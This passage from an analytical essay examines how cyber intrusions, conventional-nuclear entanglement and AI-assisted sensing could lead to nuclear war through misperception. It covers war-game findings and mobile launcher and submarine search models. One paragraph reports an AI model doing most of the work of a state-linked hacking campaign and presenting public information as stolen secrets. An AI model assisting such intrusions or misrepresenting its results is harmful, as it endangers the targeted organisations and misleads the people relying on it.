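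Early on 23 October 2010, crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. These made up one-ninth of the American land-based missile force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). Launch centres send each missile electronic queries about its condition, and these queries had fallen out of sync and jammed the link. Air & Space Forces Magazine compares the fault to 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie channel. Troops sent to the silos found no damage or sign of sabotage. Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010) reported that investigators suspected a faulty circuit board of a type that had failed before at other missile sites.

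Accounts differ on how serious this was. The Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch the missiles, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Loss of Control* stresses that the crews could no longer detect and cancel an unauthorised launch attempt. Both could be true, because the Air Force can also send launch orders from aircraft.

The White House got its briefing on Tuesday, three days after the outage, so nobody seems to have thought a war was starting. The United States still had 400 other land-based missiles and its submarines, and there was no crisis. If a state had only 50 missiles, all in silos, the same outage would have left it unsure for 45 minutes whether it could retaliate at all.

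Hacking is now another possible cause when communications fail. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, points out that a well-designed cyberattack can look like a breakdown, so a state that fears one may mistake a breakdown for an attack. Technicians may even prefer to suspect an attack, since they might otherwise be blamed for poor maintenance. Acton also cites Daniel Ellsberg's Cold War interviews with officers who tended to regard a communications blackout as an attack, though blackouts are far less likely today.

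A false belief that a cyberattack is under way may also last longer than a false missile warning, which ends when no missiles arrive. A good cyberattack leaves no trace until the victim tries to launch, so a government could find nothing wrong with its network and still be afraid.

### Code that could spy or disable

Technicians sometimes find malware, hostile software that an intruder has hidden in a network. It may be there to copy information or to shut the network down, and it is hard to tell which until someone uses it.

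Spying on a network and preparing to attack it look alike because a serious cyberattack begins with a long period of spying. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of American and Chinese cyber operations, gives examples. Before the Stuxnet malware wrecked Iranian centrifuges, earlier code had gathered the details its designers needed. The hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 had spent a long time learning how the power companies' systems worked. Armed forces call this work operational preparation of the environment. An intruder who came only to spy can also decide to attack later without leaving a sign of the change, and some evidence suggests that the Ukrainian intrusion began as ordinary espionage.

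Suppose the United States and China are in a crisis over Taiwan, and Chinese technicians find foreign code in a network that carries orders to missile units. The code is 18 months old, but a spy and an attacker would both have had to plant it early. It has exchanged more messages with its operators since the crisis began, which might mean that they are preparing to activate it for an attack or that they are spying and want more information during the crisis. The technicians can remove the code, but they cannot be sure that they have found all of it. They found it partly because the crisis made them look harder, so the timing seems more sinister than it is.

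If the code is American, officials in Washington may know that it only copies messages and that its purpose is to warn them of a Chinese launch, but they cannot easily prove this to Beijing. Acton notes that even if China's leaders believed it, they would have learned that their defences had failed and that the stolen data might help an attacker find their missiles. This could make them desperate, even though Washington considered the operation defensive.

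A state that finds malicious code in its nuclear networks may blame the wrong country. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks, and China has rivals other than the United States. Investigators get better at identifying an intruder the longer they work, but they may not have weeks in a crisis. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke recalled that officials "assumed" Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

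If Beijing blamed Washington for code that Russia had planted, the United States would have played no part in the intrusion. If the code was American but only for spying, the United States would have committed a hostile act, but not the one Beijing feared. Neither case involves adversary action in the strict sense, though Chinese leaders would have good reason to be angry in the second.

Researchers disagree about how likely such a discovery is to lead to fighting. Most studies of past cyber operations, surveys and simulations find little link between hacking and escalation. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* accepts those findings but doubts how far they apply, because the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s. The study found that American policy recognised that a rival could mistake espionage for preparation for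 an attack. Chinese writers recognised how hard the two are to tell apart, but did not discuss what might follow in a crisis. This evidence is thin and comes from a secretive system, but it supports the study's modest conclusion that nobody can dismiss the risk.

### Conventional war that reaches nuclear systems

A state can threaten a rival's nuclear forces while attacking other targets in a conventional war. *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen, 1982) describes nuclear escalation that arises as a side effect of such a war and is "neither a purposeful act of policy nor an accident."

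The article concerned NATO's northern flank. In a war, NATO's navies would have hunted Soviet submarines in northern waters to protect ships crossing the Atlantic. The Soviet Union kept many of its nuclear missile submarines in the same region. A NATO captain could have followed the plan for a conventional war while leaders in Moscow saw their second-strike force being destroyed. *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen 1992) extended the argument to land and air warfare in Europe.

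James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace applied similar reasoning to satellites, radars and communication links. Entanglement occurs when nuclear and conventional forces share such systems or bases. Acton (2018) argued in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that this could make a limited attack look like preparation for a nuclear one.

In a conventional war between the United States and Russia, Russian commanders would have an ordinary military reason to disable American early-warning satellites, which detect Russian conventional missiles and help American defences shoot them down. But the same satellites would give the first warning of a nuclear attack on the United States, so Russia would also disable them just before a nuclear strike. American officers who saw somebody disabling the satellites could therefore mistake a conventional operation for preparation for a nuclear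 attack. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". It could happen even if the United States did not fear for its second strike, which its submarines protect. In a later article, Acton writes that a cyberattack or even spying on the warning system could also cause this misreading.

*Escalation through Entanglement* also describes a "damage-limitation window". A state that hopes to destroy some of its enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used needs working satellites to find them. If those satellites are failing one by one, its leaders may become desperate to act before they lose the chance, even if they have a secure submarine force.

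Many earlier studies examined how Russia or China would react to American strikes on their command systems. Acton showed that the United States could also react dangerously to strikes on its own. American policy in 2018 explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on nuclear warning and command systems. That policy might deter such an attack, but it would also put pressure on a president to respond forcefully to one carried out for conventional military reasons.

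Malware could have the same effect by spreading further than its designers intended. Planners find it much harder to map every connection between an enemy's air-defence and nuclear networks than to estimate how far a bomb might miss, and they usually cannot test the malware on the real target first. Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and each is a possible link between the networks.

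Russian specialists have studied the problem seriously, but they doubt that their government has. In *Entanglement*, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov wrote that Russian politicians and officers underestimate the danger because they believe escalation would be deliberate. A commander who believes this would be quick to assume that a stray piece of malware was part of a plan.

### When only one side knows

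In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay worry more about intrusions that nobody detects. They start from the fact that states can show off their nuclear weapons without making them much less useful. The Soviet Union drove missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. This didn't give the United States a way to stop the missiles, but it helped the two governments agree on how terrible a war would be.

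A state that has secretly broken into a rival's launch network cannot use its access as a threat, because the rival would repair the network once it knew. Stuxnet took years to develop, and engineers fixed the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery.

Suppose North Korea believes that its missiles would launch nine times out of ten, but the United States has secretly disabled the network that carries the launch order and thinks the real chance is one in ten. In a crisis, each would expect the other to back down. The United States would act more boldly than North Korea could understand. North Korea would be more cautious if it knew about the sabotage, but the United States cannot reveal it.

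Gartzke and Lindsay set out what might happen in a crisis in each combination of break-in and discovery. The table simplifies their results.

| | Network is intact | Rival has broken in |
|---|---|---|
| **State notices nothing** | Deterrence holds | Greater risk of war |
| **State thinks it has found an intrusion that it cannot fix** | Rival can bluff, or state may strike before it loses its weapons | Rival can coerce, or state may strike before it loses its weapons |
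| **State thinks it has found and fixed an intrusion** | Growing distrust | Growing distrust |

A state in the top right-hand box is too confident, rather than alarmed or desperate. Alarm without adversary action occurs in the lower two boxes on the left, where a fault or a third party's code convinces a state that its rival has broken into its systems.

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a state that learns its forces may not work could either strike or compromise. They consider a strong state facing a weak one the most dangerous pairing, and they describe the overall increase in risk as slight, from a very low level.

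Their argument is logically sound, but it depends on a weapon that works extremely well and an attacker who is confident that it will. Acton thinks a permanent "kill switch" for a rival's nuclear command is fanciful because the rival would find other ways to send the order, so a cyberattack would at best be a "pause button". Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, later stressed how hard it is to gain covert control of a rival's NC3. But an attacker may wrongly believe that its weapon would work, and the two sides' beliefs would then still differ widely.

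### What 580 players did

No public record exists of a state disabling another's NC3 in a crisis, so *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used war games. The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six people at venues including the Naval War College and Harvard, and in countries including Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country with nuclear weapons. A neighbour of equal strength had stirred up a revolt in one of the country's regions. In the second scenario, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

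The designers randomly varied whether teams were told that they had a cyber weapon with a high chance of cutting off the neighbour's ability to launch, and whether they were told that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A quarter of the design covered teams with both the weapon and the weakness, and another quarter covered teams with neither. The wording for the weapon and the weakness was almost identical, including the uncertainty about how long the effect would last.

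| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The games did not support the best-known fear about cyberattacks on NC3, that a state will fire its nuclear weapons before it loses the ability to do so. No team without a cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, and in their written plans, no team gave fear of its own vulnerability as the reason for a nuclear strike. Among players whose team had the vulnerability but no cyber weapon, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons.

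Teams with a cyber weapon were more reckless than teams without one. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams with only the weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had the weakness. Almost a third of the teams without the weapon still planned an attack on the neighbour's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Of the 43 teams that planned to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack, and about half of those combined it with other kinds of attack. Many players thought hacking NC3 was less provocative than an air strike because it was covert.

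Some of the vulnerable teams took another dangerous step by giving junior commanders the authority to launch, or by handing the decision to an automatic system, so that a cyberattack could not stop retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if anyone successfully attacked NC3. Under that order, an outage like the one in Wyoming could start a war if a commander mistook it for an attack.

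The results are good evidence against the idea that vulnerability leads straight to a first strike, but they have limits. Only 9 per cent of teams, about ten at most, used nuclear weapons in the second scenario. If the designers divided the teams evenly, the two groups without a cyber weapon had fewer than 60 teams together. Even if none of them used nuclear weapons, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate of nuclear use is below about 5 per cent. The teams also had no live opponent, and only 16 per cent of players had nuclear expertise.

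More importantly, the players learned of the weakness from a line in a briefing. They didn't see their screens go dark or have to decide whether a fault was an attack. Some of their restraint may also have been practical, since several said they doubted that their weapons would work. A government that could still fire its weapons but expected to lose them in an hour might behave differently.

### More intruders, better tools

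With AI, some of the work of hacking takes much less human effort. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the model's output sometimes included invented passwords or public information labelled as stolen secrets.

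None of this involved a nuclear network, which is a much harder target. Easier hacking first affects the ordinary military and industrial networks around nuclear networks. Suppose that five groups are skilled enough to break into one of these ordinary networks, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaving code there in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent. If AI raises the number of capable groups to 50, the chance rises to 64 per cent.

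A government will therefore find foreign code more often, but each discovery will be weaker evidence against any particular rival. If the number of groups rises from five to 50 and all are equally active, the chance that a particular group is behind a given intrusion falls from one in five to one in 50. The risk of a wrong accusation grows if officials keep assuming, as they did in 1998, that the intruder must be the country they are about to fight.

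AI could also remove some of the clues that investigators use. Human hackers reuse code and have habits, but a model can write new code for each job or imitate another group's style. Defenders can use the same tools to analyse malware faster and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Nobody has published figures showing which effect is larger for nuclear networks. Intrusions have probably increased more than reliable attribution has sped up, because attribution also depends on secret intelligence and political judgement.

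Corrupted data may be a bigger problem than broken equipment. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that disabling one sensor achieves little because modern warning networks have so many. But the sensors feed a few large centres, where algorithms combine their data. An intruder who slightly altered the data could make officers distrust everything on their screens, especially if they did not understand the algorithms. Schneider considers this kind of attack both the most likely and the most dangerous. Even a rumour of one might cause the same distrust.

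### Separate networks and a promise not to hack them

One remedy is to keep nuclear networks separate from all others. If nuclear and conventional forces used different satellites, Russia could attack the conventional ones without appearing to prepare a nuclear strike. Malware would also have fewer ways to spread. But separation is expensive, and some malware can still enter physically separate networks through the files and spare parts that people bring in.

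Schneider adds that if a separate nuclear network also depends on a few large hubs, an attacker knows what to hit and can be more confident of the result, which makes a deliberate first strike more tempting. The safest design has separate networks, many small hubs and several routes between them, but it is also the slowest and most expensive. If the relay of 1961 had been one of several, its motor could have overheated without causing alarm in Nebraska.

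States could also agree not to launch cyber operations of any kind, including spying, against each other's nuclear forces and their command systems, as Acton proposes. They could then no longer excuse a piece of code by saying it was only for espionage, and a state that found code would at least know that somebody had broken the agreement.

A ban on such attacks would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but no government will let a rival search its most secret networks or its hackers' computers. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone could monitor a ban on a technology that depends on deception. They also expect the United States to keep preparing such attacks in case deterrence fails. The players' behaviour in the war games suggests that other governments would be tempted to do the same.

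Acton replies that fear of discovery could partly replace inspection, because each state would constantly search its own networks and a cheat would risk retaliation in kind. How well this works depends on how often a search succeeds. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and its technicians would find a hidden intrusion 20 per cent of the time. If they search and find nothing, the chance of cheating falls only to 44 per cent. If they do find something, they still have to work out who put it there.

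Shared systems make the promise hard even to draft. If it covered every satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, a state at war would have to spare equipment that was helping its enemy kill its soldiers. Leaving those satellites out would fail to address the misreading that Acton fears most.

An unverifiable agreement can still change behaviour. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal companies' secrets for commercial gain. Three years later an American intelligence centre assessed that Chinese hacking was below its earlier level and mostly aimed at defence contractors and technology firms. Acton takes this as a sign of substantial, if imperfect, compliance. An agreement not to hack nuclear command, control and communications systems would be harder to keep because the possible gain is much larger, but the shared interest in avoiding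 a mistake is also much larger.

Acton suggests a smaller step that would need no inspectors, in which states let only a president or prime minister approve an operation against another state's nuclear systems, and tell each other that they follow this rule. Gartzke and Lindsay also want the most senior leaders to understand and authorise any such operation. Hackers and their commanders know what their code is for and may not think about how it will look to the people who find it, but a president who has to sign the order can at least ask about that.

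## Fear that a rival's sensors and AI could disarm a state

A state could lose its power to retaliate if malicious code disabled its launch network, or if a rival found and destroyed all of its missiles. The second threat builds up over years and partly in public, as the rival launches radar satellites, makes its weapons more accurate and spends more on AI. Even if the rival never intends to attack, the state can still conclude that its deterrent will not last.

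### Why belief can be enough

In 2017 RAND held three workshops on nuclear war with AI researchers and nuclear specialists. Geist and Lohn (2018) drew on them in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* to explain how a technology could make a state desperate even if the rival that owned it never used it.

1. The ability to find and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons would be a huge advantage, so states pursue it even though it is extremely hard to achieve.
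2. A state that gets close may not intend to use the capability, but its rival cannot be sure of that.
3. The rival also cannot be sure whether the capability works, so it has to plan around what it believes.
4. If it believes it could lose its second strike, it comes under pressure to strike first in a crisis or to build more weapons.

Neither side can easily settle whether the rival can find the state's missiles. The crew of a missile truck that has not been attacked cannot tell whether they are well hidden or whether the rival knows where they are and has left them alone. If the rival showed that it was tracking them, it would reveal how, and the crews would change their habits. The rival also may not want to reassure the state, because a state that fears for its missiles may make concessions in a crisis.

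Even a low perceived chance of being disarmed can matter. Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its rival could destroy all its missiles, and a one-in-four chance that the rival would try in the present crisis if it could. It then sees a 5 per cent chance of losing its whole arsenal. New satellites would raise the first probability, and a worsening crisis would raise the second. In the earlier threshold model, this fear also makes waiting more dangerous, so the government needs less evidence of an attack before striking looks better than waiting.

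Geist and Lohn suggest that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. That is debatable, since a working capability would tempt its owner to use it. Their workshop participants agreed on the narrower point that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something new possible, when mistakes and misunderstandings are most likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published in March 2026, describes early "hype periods" in which people think a technology works better than it does. The article is mainly about states that trust their own systems too much, but a rival could believe the same hype.

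A state can feel threatened by capabilities intended for use against another. In 2018 the United States committed to being able to "locate, track, and target mobile systems of regional adversaries", a category that includes North Korea. Geist and Lohn point out that methods developed for hunting a small arsenal could later work against larger ones, which worries Russia and China. In a 2022 joint statement, the two governments denounced American plans that combined missile defence with precise non-nuclear weapons for "disarming strikes".

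Governments say such things partly for effect, so what they build is better evidence. Around 2000, according to Geist and Lohn, Russia thought it could protect its deterrent by relying on mobile missiles and scrapping its large silo-based ones. It has since invested in the Sarmat, a very large silo-based missile that would probably not survive a first strike without a special defence system. Geist and Lohn attribute the change to Russian anxiety about the mobile missiles. The Sarmat can also carry many warheads, which helps against missile defences, so Russia may have had more than one motive.

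### The search for a moving launcher

States put missiles on trucks because silos had become easier to destroy. Two American Minuteman III warheads fired at a Russian silo had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying it in 1985 and would have about a 96 per cent chance today (Press, 2023, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*). Of 100 silos attacked this way, about 21 would have survived in 1985 and about four would survive today.

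A mobile missile launcher is easier to destroy than a silo, but the attacker has to know where it is. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft carried out about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 43 days. According to Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, but the official survey afterwards could not confirm any. The aircrews had mostly hit decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers to their sensors.

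To estimate the effect of better sensors, suppose a satellite loses sight of a launcher that can drive in any direction at 40 km/h. The radius of the circle where the launcher could be grows by 2 km every three minutes. Suppose also that a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 4 km, an area of about 50 square km.

| Minutes since last sighting | Farthest the launcher can be | Area to search | Area compared with one warhead's | Warheads needed if it must stay on one straight road |
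|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 km | 35 sq km | 0.7 times | 1 |
| 10 | 6.7 km | 140 sq km | 2.8 times | 2 |
| 15 | 10 km | 314 sq km | 6 times | 3 |
| 30 | 20 km | 1,260 sq km | 25 times | 5 |

The area a launcher could have reached grows with the square of the delay, so an attacker who halves the delay has a quarter of the ground to cover. Against 100 launchers on open ground, an attacker would need at least 2,500 warheads after a 30-minute delay, and more in practice because the blast circles have to overlap to leave no gaps. The United States had about 1,750 warheads deployed in 2019. With a five-minute delay, 100 warheads would be enough.

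The model assumes that the last sighting was exact, that the launcher sets off at once and keeps up its speed, and that every warhead explodes where it was aimed. It also assumes that the launcher has no tunnel to hide in and cannot fire first. Assuming open ground in every direction favors the launcher, since the largest missile trucks struggle off the road, while assuming a single straight road favors the attacker. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that an attacker would need between several and a dozen warheads per launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher could use many roads or drive off them. The table's results roughly match these estimates.

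Better sensors cannot eliminate the delay between finding a launcher and hitting it, because the attacking missile takes time to arrive. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. Even if software identified a launcher instantly and a president immediately ordered the strike, the launcher could have moved 13 km by the time the first warhead landed, and the area it might be in would be 11 times the area one warhead could destroy.

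An attacker could get around this by firing from close by. Using an earlier RAND model, Geist and Lohn report that destroying each launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones if the missiles had a ten-minute flight. An accurate nuclear cruise missile fired from nearby might need only one or two, and with a flight time of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough. The opportunity would last only minutes, which would also put pressure on the attacker to take it. A state that saw such weapons arriving near its borders could reasonably think it had to use its missiles or lose them.

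The attacker could also send the launcher's new position to a missile in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear ballistic and cruise missiles to receive such updates, because an enemy might jam them or divert the warhead. One expert told Press that he wished America's enemies would let their weapons receive updates, because "we'd be in there in a minute."

### Could AI find them all?

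In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that technology is undermining states' ability to hide their arsenals. Their main example was North Korea. According to Loss's summary of their figures, twenty radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of the country's roads on up to 50 passes a day. Eight drones, four outside North Korean airspace and four inside it, could watch about 97 per cent of the roads continuously. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities, meaning its ability to attack an enemy's nuclear forces, and avoid reducing its own arsenal.

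The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green also think that a hunt for mobile missiles is more likely to succeed than the Scud hunt suggests. Their 2015 article calls that hunt a "distant data point from a technology perspective". By 2003, as Loss recounts, 15 American intelligence agencies and commands had worked together to map the roads and hiding places that Iraqi launchers might use. No Scuds appeared in that war, so the effort went untested.

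Destroying 97 per cent of the launchers would be much harder than covering 97 per cent of the roads. Even if an attacker had a 97 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independent of the others, the chance of destroying all of them would be 54 per cent if there were 20 and 16 per cent if there were 60. In practice, failures would tend to occur together, because a disguise that fooled the software once would probably fool it again.

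Loss mainly objects that Lieber and Press treat a launcher that appears in an image as one that somebody has identified. Analysts would have to pick it out among ordinary vehicles, and even a very small error rate would give them more false targets than they could handle. In Fetter and Sankaran's example, a program mistakes an ordinary vehicle for a launcher only 0.01 per cent of the time. In a country with 50 launchers and 50 million other vehicles, it would report 5,000 false targets, or 100 for every real launcher. An attacker could send drones to check each report, but the launchers would keep moving during the checks.

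It is also hard to train a program to recognise missile launchers. Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, pointed out that there are many pictures of lorries and few of missile launchers. If a training set had ten launchers in 10,000 pictures, a program that called everything a lorry would be right 99.9 per cent of the time and never find a launcher. Engineers can add artificial pictures of launchers, but the program may then mistake more lorries for launchers.

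Part of their argument is out of date. They wrote that AI could not learn rich concepts from a few examples or easily carry knowledge from one task to another, and general-purpose models have since become much better at both. Their other objections depend less on the state of AI. A state hiding its launchers controls how they look and may save its best disguises for a war. The attacker cannot test its program under realistic conditions without starting a war.

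Fetter and Sankaran cite an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles as a cautionary example. It worked well under ideal conditions but did badly when the developers switched to a sensor that viewed several missiles from almost overhead. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its reported success rate was 90 per cent. A president relying on the reported rate might believe that a disarming strike was possible when it was not.

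The sensors have limits too. Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran found that, over a year of weather at four American submarine and bomber bases, all four would have been visible at once less than 1 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud but costs much more. MacDonald's MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that tracking mobile launchers from space would take at least 50 radar satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap countermeasures, some of which states already have, could still defeat the system.

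Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, and Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. But each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the large military satellites in a 2007 American design would have covered. Matching one large satellite's coverage would therefore take about 100 small ones, at a total cost of $500 million to $1 billion, compared with roughly $1 billion for each additional large satellite. So radar coverage has not become nearly as cheap as the price of a small satellite suggests, though the 100 small satellites would pass over a given road more often and an enemy would find it harder to destroy them all.

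Hiding can be cheaper. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile carried in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Even with the best satellite pictures, an adversary could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. A state could also send out hundreds of false radio signals for every real one, and generative AI could make the false ones more convincing. Researchers can often fool an image-recognition program by changing an image in ways too small for a person to notice, sometimes without access to the program. Fetter and Sankaran add that neither the attackers nor the defenders of such programs have found a method that always works.

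Press accepts that early programs were easy to fool, but argues that machine learning is good at picking out faint patterns from noise and will improve as it gets more data. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied to Loss and Johnson that AI would not have to work alone. Human analysts could check its results, spies could narrow the search, and swarms of cheap drones could carry several kinds of sensor to reduce false reports. Nor would AI have to work all the time, because an attacker could wait for a brief period when it happened to know where all its rival's nuclear forces were.

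The published evidence better supports the sceptics about Russia and China. Both have more launchers, far more territory and greater skill at deception than North Korea, and an attacker would have to succeed almost completely on its first attempt. North Korea is more exposed because its territory is small and its best missiles depend on a limited road network. These judgements may not last. In FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), Paul Bracken describes mobile missiles and the search for them as evolving in response to each other.

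The sceptics' evidence is less comforting to the state that owns the launchers. An attacker who is 80 per cent sure of destroying every launcher will probably hold back, because one surviving warhead could destroy a city. But at those odds, the defender has only a 20 per cent chance of being able to retaliate. Press notes that even those who doubt AI's abilities concede that commanders will be less confident that their forces would survive. Loss and Johnson expect small nuclear powers to protect themselves against AI-assisted targeting in ways that could be dangerous. The two camps disagree much more about whether a disarming strike would work than about whether the fear of one could do harm.

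### Submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find than trucks, largely because the sea is so big. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange in the journal International Security, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable.

Fetter and Sankaran examined the submarine-detection methods that cause the most excitement. Radar satellites might pick up the waves made by a fast, shallow submarine, but only if the operators already knew where to look. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of five knots, a submarine makes no detectable surface waves. A steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Ordinary magnetic sensors can detect a hull that has been well treated to reduce this disturbance from a few hundred metres away. Because the disturbance fades with the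 cube of distance, a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive has only ten times the range. Quantum sensors, which measure magnetic fields by their effects on tiny particles or circuits, might therefore have a range of a few kilometres, or ten at the theoretical limit. They would also have to distinguish the submarine's signal from natural magnetic noise many times stronger.

American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square km of ocean with Russia still in range of their missiles. A drone flying at 120 km/h with a sensor reaching 5 km to each side could search 28,800 square km a day. Covering the whole area once a day would take more than 10,000 drones in the air at all times, which Fetter and Sankaran compare to the number of commercial aircraft in flight. Underwater drones move at about a tenth of the speed, so the same search would take about 100,000 of them.

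Kallenborn points out that a submarine is much easier to find if the searcher sees it leave port. At five knots, it could be anywhere in about 78,000 square km of sea after one day, if half of the circle around the port is land. Three of the same drones could cover that area. After ten days, the area would be nearly 8 million square km, and the search would need about 270 drones. Most of the submarine's safety therefore comes from getting away unobserved in the first days.

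Geography therefore matters a great deal, because rivals can wait for submarines that have to pass through narrow waters. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how sensors laid in advance across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could warn of Russian submarines entering the Atlantic. Fetter and Sankaran think magnetic sensors might be useful in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, which Chinese submarines can use to reach the open Pacific. An American naval research programme, Task Force Ocean, has also tried to train AI to track submarines better than people can.

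Detecting a submarine in a strait is easier than following it for weeks. Fetter and Sankaran think only a nuclear-powered underwater drone would have the speed and endurance to keep up, and the submarine could release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys. Press is more impressed by the trend, citing sceptics' own 2023 estimates that fairly mature quantum sensors will be in use in roughly a decade.

For now the United States has little reason to grow desperate about its submarines, and nothing published shows that anyone can track them all. China has more reason to worry, because its rivals can watch the straits and have long experience hunting submarines. It also cannot know what American sensors have picked up. If it came to doubt its submarines, it would have to rely more on its land-based missiles, which also have problems.

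### What a frightened state does about it

A state that fears for its missiles has many ways to protect them, and some make a false alarm more dangerous.

| Response | How it helps retaliation | Effect on the danger from false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | More survive | Small, though rivals may build more too |
| Decoys and disguise | The rival has more to find | Small |
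| Sending forces out of their bases in a crisis | The rival loses track of them | Can look like preparation for an attack |
| Keeping warheads on launchers | Forces can fire quickly | Less time to discover a mistake |
| Letting commanders launch on their own authority | Forces can fire if the capital is gone | More people can act on a false report |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before they can be destroyed | A false report can lead directly to launch |

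Adding launchers is the simplest response. If a rival can destroy 95 per cent of them, a state with 20 expects one to survive and a state with 100 expects five. The drawback is an arms race, which may not stay between two countries. Loss describes how North Korea could build more missiles to escape American targeting, and the United States could improve its targeting to keep up. The American system might then be good enough to threaten China's much larger force, and China would have to respond too.

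Moving forces out of their bases is safest when it is routine, because a launcher that is always on patrol gives no signal when a crisis begins. Fetter and Sankaran warn that if a state waits until it is frightened, a rival's satellites might detect the preparations and the rival's leaders might decide to strike before the forces scatter. Kallenborn imagines Russian leaders seeing American bombers leave their bases and wondering whether the United States fears a strike or is preparing one.

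Delegating launch authority is more dangerous still. Suppose that in a bad month a president with access to every sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that a nuclear attack has begun, and that each of 20 field commanders, with poorer information and unreliable radios, has a 1 in 200 chance. If only the president can order a launch, the risk is 0.1 per cent. If any of the commanders can too, it is nearly 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the commanders' mistakes would not be independent, but adding people with worse information can only raise the risk. Keeping warheads and missiles together raises it further, because it removes a delay in which a commander could learn that the report was false.

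Fear that a rival's sensors could expose its missiles can lead a state to adopt launch on warning, which makes it depend on the accuracy of its own sensors to avoid starting a war by mistake. According to Geist and Lohn, Russia's renewed investment in silo missiles amounts to adopting this posture. If a warning system gives one false alarm every 1,000 days and leaders act on one in 100 of them, they will launch by mistake about once in 270 years. If fear for their missiles leads them to act on one in 20, they will do so about once in 55 years, even though the sensors are no less accurate.

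Some responses alarm the other side in turn. In 2015 Russia revealed plans for a nuclear-powered underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that would carry a very large nuclear warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably meant it as a last-resort way to retaliate if American defences stopped its missiles, but Western observers took it for a doomsday weapon.

Loss argues that for North Korea the most effective measures are also the most likely to undermine stability. Disguise and decoys may be a partial exception, if the evidence that they can defeat AI is sound, because they protect missiles without pressuring anyone to fire. But they do not hide a launcher's radio messages or its support convoy, and a state that doubts its disguise works may also adopt launch on warning.

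Rivals could also limit the threat itself by agreeing to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile launchers, as Geist and Lohn suggest. According to the search calculation, if such an agreement raised the shortest flight time from five minutes to 15, the area to search would be nine times as large, however good the attacker's software was. Inspectors can also check a missile battery's location much more easily than an algorithm's capabilities. But ships, aircraft and submarines can carry suitable missiles and move closer within days.

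### Fear of a rival's lead in AI

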